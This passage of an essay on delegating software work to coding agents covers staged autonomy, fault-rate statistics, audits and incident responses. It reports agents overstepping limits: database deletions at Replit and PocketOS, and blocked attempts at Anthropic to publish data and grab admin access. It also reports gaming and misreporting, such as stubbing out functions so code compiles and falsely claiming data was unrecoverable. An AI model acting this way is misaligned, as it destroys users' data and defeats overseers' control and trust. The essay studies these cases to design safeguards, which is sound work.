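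The number of pull requests doesn't account for the time spent on clean-up. Codex copies patterns that already exist in the repository, including bad ones, and the team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". This couldn't keep pace with the agents' output, so the engineers wrote their preferences down as rules, such as using shared tools instead of writing a new version each time. Scheduled agents now look for code that breaks the rules and open small pull requests to fix it. People can review most of these pull requests in under a minute, and the changes then merge automatically. A review that short is unlikely to catch much, so the clean-up is close to autonomous as well.

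Few checks can block a merge. If a test fails unpredictably, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo's reason is that corrections take little effort while waiting loses a lot of time, but Lopopolo adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team that produced less. The cost formula also supports the policy, because a fault in an internal trial product mostly inconveniences colleagues, so *L* is small, while the engineers' attention is scarce, so *c* is large. The payments company could reasonably copy this policy for its internal dashboard but not for refunds, where *L* is much larger.

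Lopopolo warns that other teams should not assume an agent can take a feature from prompt to merge without similar work on structure and tools, "at least, not yet". Models have improved a great deal since February, so less of that work is probably needed now. But Lopopolo gives no fault rates, and the team didn't know how well the design of an entirely agent-written system would hold up over several years.

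### Approval at both ends

Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, requires human approval at the beginning and end of its pipeline for AI products. After a new feature is requested, people check and approve its specification. Agents then turn it into a technical plan and smaller tasks, write and test the code, and open a pull request, which an engineer reviews.

The company calls this "on the loop", but it is human-approved in the sense used here, because the work can't finish without an engineer's review. The approved specification should make that review easier, because the engineer can compare the code with something people have already agreed to instead of inferring the intention from the agent's summary. But there is a long gap between approving the specification and reviewing the code. If the agents misread the specification when they draw up the technical plan, the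 engineer may not find out until the code is finished.

Red Hat tries to catch such errors earlier by never letting an agent review its own work and by setting hard limits that the model can't override. It also runs automated evaluations before any code ships and before anyone updates an agent's *skills*, the reusable instructions for particular jobs. Testing the instructions is a good idea because a careless edit to them can affect every later change, and other companies could easily copy the practice. Red Hat describes what the pipeline is designed to do but gives no results.

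### Agents that run unattended and return their work

An Adobe team keeps prices and promotions correct on the company's website in more than 90 countries and 30 languages. According to Anthropic, the team's agents build and check the pages in auto mode, without permission prompts, and engineers review the finished pull requests. A wrong price on a public page can cost money within minutes, so this final review is worth keeping even if the agents are usually right.

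Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes agents that study cases the driving software missed, propose changes, run experiments and try again. Kai Zhou, a Nuro engineer, started one at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

This works because the agent can tell from an evaluation score whether each attempt was an improvement. Another Nuro team uses the same method to reduce a program's memory use. But an agent might raise the score without improving the software's driving, so whoever reads the pull requests in the morning has to check how it achieved the gain.

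Zhou's agent worked unsupervised for seven hours, but its changes still needed approval. Agents can also start work without a person prompting them. Anthropic reports that at CircleCI, which builds and tests software for other companies, over four in five of the repair agent's tasks now start automatically when a build fails.

Some of the people Vorwerck interviewed go back to approving individual actions in certain situations. Zhou does so when Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. All three keep control of actions that reach other people or live systems, and such actions are often impossible to undo.

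These exceptions are more believable than the successes around them, because an advertisement has no obvious reason to invent them.

### Two large rewrites

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. Programmers manage memory themselves in Zig, while Rust rejects many memory mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that porting the 535,496 lines took 11 days and about $165,000 of AI at list prices. He thinks it would have taken three engineers a year by hand. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.

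Sumner decided to port everything at once and keep the new code as close to the old as possible. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate each pattern, then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two more looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning. A fourth copy then applied their corrections.

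When the agents made mistakes, he changed their instructions instead of repairing the code. About two minutes into the full run, agents that shared a working copy began running commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work, so he forbade those commands. Later, agents assigned to make the code compile replaced broken functions with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

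He then had to decide whether to merge more than a million new lines. He read a lot of the code beside the original, but nobody could read all of it carefully in 11 days. His main evidence was Bun's existing test suite, which has about 60,000 tests that make over a million checks. The tests are written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on the new version. Once they all passed on six platforms, he confirmed that none were being skipped, tried some commands himself and merged. The same person had briefed the agents and approved the result. This is usually unwise, but here he could rely on tests that existed before the task began.

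By early July, the team had fixed all 19 faults it knew the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the old program carried out a necessary step inside an *assertion*, a line that checks an assumption. Rust removes that kind of assertion from the version users receive, so the step was missing there, although the developers' version still worked.

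Another fault arose because an agent used a temporary value of 64 where the old code had 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some projects needed. A comment beside the value marked it as temporary, so a careful reader would have had a fair chance of noticing it.

The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one, though the old code may have had plenty of room for improvement. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, recalls that Sumner's early habit of tackling problems before he was ready taught him a lot but produced mediocre engineering.

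GitHub's rewrite was more gradual. The company used Copilot to move the software that runs its Copilot coding agent to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) puts the result at 800,000 lines and says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. Old and new code ran together, so GitHub could keep releasing new versions throughout. In late August, GitHub (2026) announced that its command-line tool was running on the new software, although the tool's interface was still in the old language. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) says that one engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work and put the AI bill at about $120,000.

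GitHub therefore had 128 chances to reject a change, whereas Sumner had one large decision to make. But if the pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged 6,250 lines each, which would take about 21 hours to read at 300 lines an hour, so GitHub's reviewers probably relied heavily on tests too. The gradual approach also makes faults easier to locate, because a fault that appears after a release is likely to be in the part that just changed.

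In both rewrites, the old program defined correct behaviour, which let tests replace most line-by-line review. This worked only for behaviour that someone had thought to test, and the 19 faults show that Bun's users also depended on untested behaviour.

Translating a large codebase into another programming language can therefore be easier to delegate than making a small change to what the code does. If the payments company translated its refund service, it could run years of past refunds through both versions and compare every amount. If it changed how much customers are owed, even in ten lines of code, the past refunds couldn't confirm that the new amounts were right.

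### Which authority has changed hands

Agents carried out nearly all the work in these cases. The companies differed more in how they answered the other questions:

| | OpenAI's product | Red Hat | Nuro's overnight research | Bun's port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it? | An engineer, or a schedule for clean-up | Whoever requests a feature | An engineer | Sumner |
| Who plans it? | Agents, from a prompt | Agents, from an approved specification | Agents, towards a score engineers chose | Sumner chose the method; agents worked out the details |
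| Who approves it? | Often only other agents | An engineer | An engineer | Sumner |
| Who changes the rules? | Engineers decide; agents write the checks | People, with automated evaluations of new skills | Engineers, through settings | Sumner, through prompts |
| What made it workable? | Enforced architecture | A specification to review against | A measurable target | Existing tests |

*From Assistance to Agency* examines whether agents in build and release systems receive authority. It separates work inside the system, such as writing a fix or rerunning a test, from changes to the system's own rules, such as who must approve a release or when to return to an old version. None of the research prototypes and commercial products it covers let an agent change the rules without a person's approval. People usually kept control of merging too. Repairnator, an early example, watches for failed builds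 and writes repairs, then opens a pull request so that a person can decide whether to merge them.

According to this study, products that companies describe as autonomous have mostly taken over planning and execution, while people still approve the results. The study draws on selected examples rather than a systematic review, and relies partly on vendors' own documents.

Human control of merging is now a common choice, but the available products no longer require it. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026) describes Agent Merge, a feature that can repair failing checks, respond to reviewers and complete the merge. Developers choose which of these steps to allow. OpenAI's agents were merging their own changes by February.

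The finding about rules has held up better, but OpenAI's product comes close to contradicting it. Codex writes the settings for the build system, the release tools and the linters that constrain its own code, and Lopopolo mentions no separate approval for changes to them. Without one, an agent could loosen its own limits, though there is no sign that this happened. A company that copies this arrangement should still require a person to approve changes to those files, which are few enough to read properly.

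### AI laboratories

AI laboratories have an extra problem because their agents help build the models that later agents will run on. An engineer at the payments company can restore the old code after an agent makes a bad change to refunds, but if a laboratory's agent introduces a fault into the code that trains or tests a model, restoring the old code doesn't repair a model that has already finished training. The laboratory's agent can also influence how its successors behave, even if it isn't allowed to change anyone's permissions.

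The tools have become circular too. Claude Code has run on Claude's port of Bun since June 2026.

Agents at OpenAI launch and watch training runs as part of their research work. OpenAI (2026) says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it monitors every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR (2026) reports in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers have found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

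Auto mode is the default for all internal use of Claude Code at Anthropic, and staff told Willison that almost everyone there uses it. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked. One agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another needed only read access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control. A third tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips.

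These were successes for the classifier, as Anthropic says, but the article doesn't report how many harmful actions got through. If the classifier caught harmful actions at the same rate as in the experiment with paid testers, roughly one would get through for every eight it blocked. The third agent also seems to have had enough access to do the damage, which it should not have had.

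## Giving an activity more or less autonomy over time

The payments company based most of its assignments on rough estimates, because its agents had done little of the work. As the agents do more, the managers can replace the estimates with evidence. Bug fixes in the internal dashboard are a good place to start, since the managers required approval there only until someone confirmed that the dashboard used a copy of the sales data.

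The senior database engineer confirms that the dashboard reads a nightly copy. She also finds that its account could open the live database, so she removes that access. The boundary is now sound, but nobody knows how often the agent gets dashboard fixes wrong.

### Widening autonomy in stages

A careful way to test whether an agent can be given more autonomy is to run it first alongside the existing process without acting on its output, then with human approval, then without review on a small share of the work, and then more widely. Managers should write down the criteria for passing each stage before it begins. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever results they get.

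Google uses a similar sequence for agents that respond to outages. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how an agent starts by proposing remedies for a person to approve. It may act alone in a well-defined kind of incident only after sustained, statistically significant success on cases that experts have checked. A proposal to "roll back" gets no credit unless it names the exact program and version. Google's agent now acts alone in minor incidents and needs approval for critical operations. The paper gives neither the agent's success rate nor the threshold it had to pass.

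Pan (2026), in *Let the Agent Answer the Page First*, recommends much the same order, with investigation before action. An agent that only investigates can at worst post a misleading paragraph, while a wrong restart can turn a partial outage into a full one. Pan also values the approval stage because it produces a record of good and bad proposals that people can later use to argue for or against more autonomy.

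An agent can be very useful while it is still limited to reading. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in the service behind Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. It posted a diagnosis within 14 minutes of an alarm at 2:33 a.m., and an engineer decided what to do. Reading made up 96.9 per cent of the agent's actions, so the team probably loses little speed by controlling the rest.

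The payments company's dashboard team fixes about 15 faults a week. The managers define a serious fault as one that shows a wrong figure someone could act on, or makes the dashboard unusable for a day. They then write this plan:

| Stage | What happens to the agent's fixes | Test | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | The team discards them after comparing them with an engineer's | At least 20 of 25 are good enough to use, and the agent never tries to cross its boundary | Under 2 weeks |
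| Approval | An engineer approves each one | At most one serious fault in 60, counting any that staff report within two weeks of release | 6 weeks |
| Small unreviewed share | A random one in five takes effect without approval, and an engineer reads it within a week | No serious fault in 30 unreviewed fixes | 10 weeks |
| Wider use | All fixes inside the boundary take effect, and an engineer reads one in ten afterwards | Fewer than four serious faults in any 60 | Open-ended |

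In the parallel run, the engineer repairs each fault before she sees the agent's version. Two different repairs can both be right, so she compares what the dashboard shows rather than the code. She can also use old faults if the agent works from a copy of the repository made before the repair, so that it can't find the answer in the history. This stage is short because the team has to repair every new fault twice.

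The later tests count faults, which takes more effort than counting approvals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner's proposal to give an agent more autonomy for a type of action once people approve about 95 per cent of its requests without changes. It adds that nobody has measured whether this threshold is right. Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, which would qualify the agent for more autonomy under this rule, but most paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

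In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) describe a scheme that promotes an agent one skill at a time. The agent qualifies when people correct its work less often than they did three evaluation periods earlier and the correction rate is below a fixed ceiling. A person must also authorise the promotion. Weber and Taneja warn that few corrections may mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting occasional faults to find out which.

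Taken literally, the rule would also never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its correction rate can't fall. Weber and Taneja, whose company developed the system, had an AI model judge the quality of the system's answers to 40 to 60 prompts, but they did not test whether the rule promotes the right agents.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each change has a chance *p* of containing a serious fault, independently of the others. The chance that *n* changes in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

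(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Dividing 3 by the number of changes an agent has made without a fault gives an approximate 95 per cent upper bound on its fault rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean changes the bound is 1 per cent, because an agent with a 1 per cent fault rate would make 300 clean changes in a row only about one time in 20.

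The same record doesn't support the claim that the fault rate is below 0.5 per cent, because an agent with a rate of exactly 0.5 per cent would still produce 300 clean changes 22 per cent of the time.

| Clean changes in a row | 95% upper bound on the fault rate | Time at 15 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Under a week |
| 30 | 10% | 2 weeks |
| 60 | 5% | 4 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 20 weeks |
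| 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly 4 years |

People trust a short record of success more than they should. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who gave an AI agent 11 repair jobs and told it to leave the working files alone. The first ten went smoothly, but in the eleventh the agent followed links out of a test folder and deleted about 48,000 live files. The details are uncertain because the story comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online. Still, ten successful jobs in a row would have been compatible with a failure rate of one in four.

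How long a record needs to be depends on the loss from a fault (*L*), the cost of a review (*c*) and the share of faults a reviewer catches (*d*). By the earlier cost formula, a team can show that approval no longer pays for itself after about

*n* = 3 × *d* × *L* / *c*

clean changes. Suppose a serious dashboard fault costs $1,000, a review costs $50, and the reviewer catches half the faults. The team then needs 30 clean fixes. For refund code, where a fault costs $10,000, it needs 300.

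The managers allow one fault in the approval stage, but not two. One fault in 60 changes gives an upper bound on the fault rate of about 8 per cent, which is below the 10 per cent at which approval would be worthwhile for the dashboard, while two faults raise the bound to slightly above 10 per cent.

A team that runs four schema migrations a year would need 75 years to collect 300 results. A track record therefore can't realistically justify autonomy for rare and dangerous activities, which supports the same practitioner's advice to permanently require approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage. When evidence is merely slow to accumulate, reducing *L* is often quicker. If a gradual release cuts the loss by four-fifths, the team needs only a fifth as many clean changes.

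*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team that relaxes its rules after dependency updates have run for three months without incident. At five updates a week, that is 65 updates, which is fair evidence that fewer than one in 20 breaks something but almost no evidence about malicious updates, which might be one in 10,000. The paper's more useful advice is to record the level of autonomy for each class of work as an explicit team decision, with a history of changes, so the level doesn't depend on individual habits.

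### Auditing after release

Once work takes effect unreviewed, the company can still *audit* it by reading a sample afterwards. Suppose agents across the company merge 200 unreviewed changes a week, engineers audit 10 per cent, 1 per cent of changes are faulty, and an auditor notices half of the faults she reads. The expected number of findings per week is

200 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1

The company can therefore expect one finding in ten weeks, during which agents will have merged about 20 faulty changes. There is a 37 per cent chance that the audits will find nothing in that time. At 30 minutes per change, each finding takes 100 hours of an engineer's time.

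An audit this small is a poor way to detect a rising fault rate. If the rate tripled to 3 per cent, the auditors would find three faults in ten weeks on average, but one time in five they would find one or none. The company should rely on faster signals, such as rollbacks, complaints and changes that engineers later reverse. Audits are better suited to faults that produce none of these signals, such as a security hole or a figure that is slightly wrong.

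The company can also choose better which changes to audit and when. Auditors should read more of the changes where a missed fault would do more damage, but they should pick some at random, because only a random sample can be used to estimate the overall fault rate. They can audit more heavily just after a new model arrives. If they read half of all changes for two weeks, they cover as many as in ten ordinary weeks.

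### What breaks the sums

*A new model version* disrupts these plans most often, because the record describes an agent the company no longer uses. The plan for the dashboard takes about 18 weeks. METR estimates that the length of task AI can handle doubles in slightly less time than that, so the supplier will probably replace the model before the plan is finished. If the managers restarted the count with each new model, they might never finish.

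A new model is usually better on average, but it can be worse at one job. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording and checking what coding agents do, recommends replaying old tasks and automatically lowering an agent's autonomy if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. As a compromise, the managers require the new version to first repair 60 old dashboard faults correctly. It then keeps its predecessor's level of autonomy, but for two weeks an engineer reads every fix that would normally go unreviewed.

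The software and instructions around the model change too. The agent that diagnoses faults at Kiro has 107 playbooks. It drafts new ones after unfamiliar incidents, and engineers review them. The new playbooks probably make the agent better, but they also mean that its record from two months ago is that of a slightly different agent.

An agent's record looks better than it should if engineers give it the easier tasks first. Suppose four in five dashboard faults are easy, and the agent gets 0.2 per cent of those wrong but 6 per cent of the hard ones. Its overall error rate is about 1.4 per cent. If engineers give it only easy faults at first, it has a 55 per cent chance of producing 300 correct fixes in a row, which would lead managers to conclude that its error rate is below 1 per cent. When they then give it every fault, it will get about one hard fix in 17 wrong. In the dashboard plan,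 software therefore picks the unreviewed fixes at random.

Faults that nobody looked for count as successes. If people notice only a fraction *d* of the faults, the upper bound on the fault rate after *n* apparently clean changes is 3/(*n* × *d*). If they notice half, 300 such changes support only the claim that the rate is below 2 per cent. The dashboard is a favourable case because staff see errors within a day, whereas refunds that are a cent too small could go unnoticed for years.

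*Repeated attempts* are a subtler problem. Suppose the managers restart the count after every fault and promote the agent once it makes 60 clean fixes in a row. An agent with almost any fault rate would eventually be promoted. With a 5 per cent fault rate, this would take about 414 fixes on average. Weber and Taneja's rule has a similar weakness, because each new evaluation period gives the agent another chance to pass. To avoid this problem, managers can set the sample size in advance and, after a failure, count the whole record rather than only the latest part.

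The formula also assumes that the changes are independent. If 300 fixes all use one correct rounding function, they are closer to one successful trial than to 300.

### Autonomy that grows without a decision

Engineers often give agents more autonomy by changing their own settings, without any of these tests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked this practice in late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with around 750 sessions.

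More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between one stop and the next.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have switched from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

This is plausible. They most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32 per cent of cases), which suggests that they were paying attention. Software also suits this kind of supervision because people can test the result before they release it.

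However, the figures may not show earned trust. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have trusted it more from the start. Some may have changed a default setting only because they disliked it. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced people may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And 17 per cent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which an inattentive user would also notice eventually.

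Anthropic also interprets two opposite trends favourably. Among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as a sign of a better agent, and the rise among customers as a sign of active oversight. Both interpretations could be right, since the groups and measures differ, but if a fall and a rise can both be good signs, an interruption rate alone can't show whether oversight is working. The study doesn't measure how many serious faults got through, which it would need to do to show that.

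Two other findings are compatible with drift. Between October and January, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily rather than jumping when new models came out, so people seem to have been getting used to the agent as well as responding to its improvement. When agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models worked on complex tasks, humans were involved in 67 per cent of their actions, compared with 87 per cent for the simplest tasks. The difference is partly unavoidable, because a complex task has too many steps for anyone to approve them all.

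*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes the same pattern at a software company. Developers there start by approving every edit and command, then switch to an autonomous mode at their own pace as they become more confident. The paper treats this as a good way to build trust. It may well be, but developers who had stopped reading the approval prompts could become confident just as quickly.

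A more ambitious idea is to let the agent adjust its own autonomy. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, who found it frustrating to set the right level of autonomy and said their preferences changed over time. They then built a coding agent that adapts its autonomy to how each developer responds to it. This would save effort, but if a developer approves everything out of habit, the agent could take that as permission to do more on its own. It would be safer if the agent could lower its autonomy by itself but needed a person to check the fault record before raising it.

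An organisation can usually tell earned trust from drift by asking what evidence someone had when the autonomy level changed. If nobody can say when it changed, it was drift, even if the agent deserves the trust. Each month, the payments company compares its agents' actual settings with its record of activities. When it finds a difference, the activity's owner either tests the new level or restores the old one.

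### When incidents narrow autonomy

Organisations mostly reduce autonomy after something has gone wrong. Adding an approval is the obvious response, but the incident may show that the operating model was unsuitable or that a boundary was missing.

#### Replit

Replit lets people build programs by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025, the agent deleted the production database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, during a *code freeze*, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself.

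*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which classifies agent failures, rates this agent as semi-autonomous. Lemkin had given it a task, but it ran several consequential commands without approval for each one. In effect this was bounded autonomous work, but nothing enforced a boundary around the live data because the freeze was only an instruction.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying this would prevent such deletions "categorically". Replit also improved its rollback tools and began work on a mode in which the agent only plans. Separating the databases deals with the cause of the deletion. The planning mode lets people discuss an idea safely, but it wouldn't have protected Lemkin once he let the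 agent start work.

#### Amazon

The facts are harder to establish in Amazon's case. Its shopping site went down for nearly six hours in March 2026. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes an internal note about a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". In the note, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that someone deleted a reference to generative AI from the note before the meeting, and that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

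Amazon gives a different account. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that did involve AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

If Amazon is right, the work was human-directed, and a rule about AI-written code would not have caught the mistake. A senior engineer might have recognised the advice as outdated, but only if she knew that part of the system. Amazon also acknowledges that its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The internal note mentioned a high blast radius, so both accounts suggest that the boundary was weak, regardless of how large a part AI played.

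Another Amazon incident involved more autonomy. In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, engineers allowed Kiro to change a tool that customers use to track cloud costs. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the tool was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon called this an "extremely limited event". The Stack reports that Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access, without specifying who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The operating model was probably wrong here as well, because deleting a live environment should need approval.

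#### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the hosting company. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April 2026.

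Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. While trying to fix something unrelated, it found an access key on the user's computer and used it to delete the database. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered keys with narrower access. A person who deleted the same storage through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a request sent by a program took effect immediately.

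Railway recovered the data, partly because it keeps separate backups for disasters. It then extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and promised to make the scope of each key clearer. Both are boundaries, and the delay protects even customers who choose the wrong key.

Approval might not have prevented this deletion. The request identified the storage only by a string of letters and numbers, so a reviewer would have had to look up the string to know that the storage held live data.

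| Incident | Operating model | Boundary | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Effectively bounded autonomous | Main fault: the agent could reach live data, and only an instruction enforced the freeze | None for each command |
| Amazon's cost tool | Probably too autonomous for a live service | The agent could delete the environment | Amazon added peer review for production access |
| Amazon's shopping site, on Amazon's account | Human-directed | Main fault: one mistake spread too far | Reported senior sign-off, which Amazon disputes |
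| PocketOS | Autonomous in practice, on a system outside the task | Main fault: an over-powerful key and instant deletion | The request gave an approver little to judge |

These four incidents can't show that boundaries generally matter more than approval, because deletions that an approver stops are rarely reported. But the incidents do suggest that it is useful for investigators to ask first how the agent was able to do the damage, then whether it should have been acting alone, and only then whether someone should have approved the action.

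### How far to narrow

A single bad incident often leads to a complete ban. Pan describes organisations that refuse to let an agent even read logs after hearing that one team's automation took down its live service. Restricting only the action that failed is usually better. After the cost-tool incident, for example, a company could forbid its agent to delete environments but still let it diagnose faults.

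Not every fault should lead to a demotion. At 200 changes a week and a 1 per cent fault rate, the payments company should expect two faults a week even when nothing has changed. For the dashboard, the managers set the limit at four serious faults in 60 fixes. An agent with a true fault rate of 2 per cent would reach this limit by chance about 3 per cent of the time, while one whose rate had risen to 10 per cent would reach it 86 per cent of the time. But a single attempt to reach the live database is enough to stop the agent, because this should never happen.

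A company can also narrow autonomy for a single action. Google's agents send their remedies through a separate system that checks the state of the live services. If that system detects unusual risk, it requires an engineer to approve an action that the agent could normally take alone. For example, an agent might drain traffic from a group of machines on its own on a quiet night but need approval during a regional peak.

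Narrowing autonomy requires people who can take the work back. If the payments company returned its low-risk changes to human approval, it would need another 12 hours of review a day, so it would have to pause the less urgent changes. The reviewers would also need enough skill to judge the work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that it is counterproductive to try to preserve manual skills that can't scale, and that engineers should concentrate on designing limits and evaluations. But Google's system still sends the riskiest and most unfamiliar cases to an engineer, so someone has to stay in practice.

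### Triggers for reassessment and who may order a change

An assignment can become wrong without any incident. The managers therefore agree on a list of events that reopen the question:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| New model, tools or standing instructions | Replay old faults, then read every unreviewed fix for two weeks | The activity's owner |
| Four serious faults in 60 fixes | Return to approval | Automatic |
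| Attempt to cross a boundary | Stop the agent | Automatic, or any engineer on call |
| The work affects something new, such as a dashboard figure that starts to determine shopkeepers' fees | Return to approval until the managers have repeated the original assessment | The owner of either system |
| Change in a law, contract or card-industry rule | Check which decisions people must make | Head of security |
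| Reviewers keep finding nothing, or miss planted faults | Test whether to widen autonomy or repair the approval | The manager responsible for the approval |
| Six months since the last assessment | Repeat it | The activity's owner |

The sixth trigger is the only one that can lead to more autonomy. Without it, engineers would keep approving work long after their approval had stopped being useful.

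Suppliers can also change the level of autonomy, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default. The payments company fixes this setting centrally and treats any change in a supplier's defaults as a new version.

Reducing an activity's autonomy should be easy. Any engineer on call should be able to stop an agent or return an activity to approval without asking, and managers should never penalise anyone for a false alarm. Google gives its engineers a "Red Button" that can pause every action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw agents' right to act alone everywhere at once. Weber and Taneja let software reduce an agent's autonomy automatically but require a person to authorise each increase.

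At the payments company, only the owner of an activity can give it more autonomy. She has to record the evidence, the model version and the date the decision expires, and a second person who doesn't benefit from the time saved has to agree. For anything that touches card systems, that person is the head of security. The agent can present its record but can't edit it or change its own level of autonomy.

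Narrowing an activity's autonomy is much easier than widening it, so temporary restrictions could accumulate and become permanent. Each restriction therefore expires after two weeks unless the owner confirms it and gives a reason. If the agent tried to cross a boundary, however, the restriction stays until someone has found out how it did so and closed the gap.
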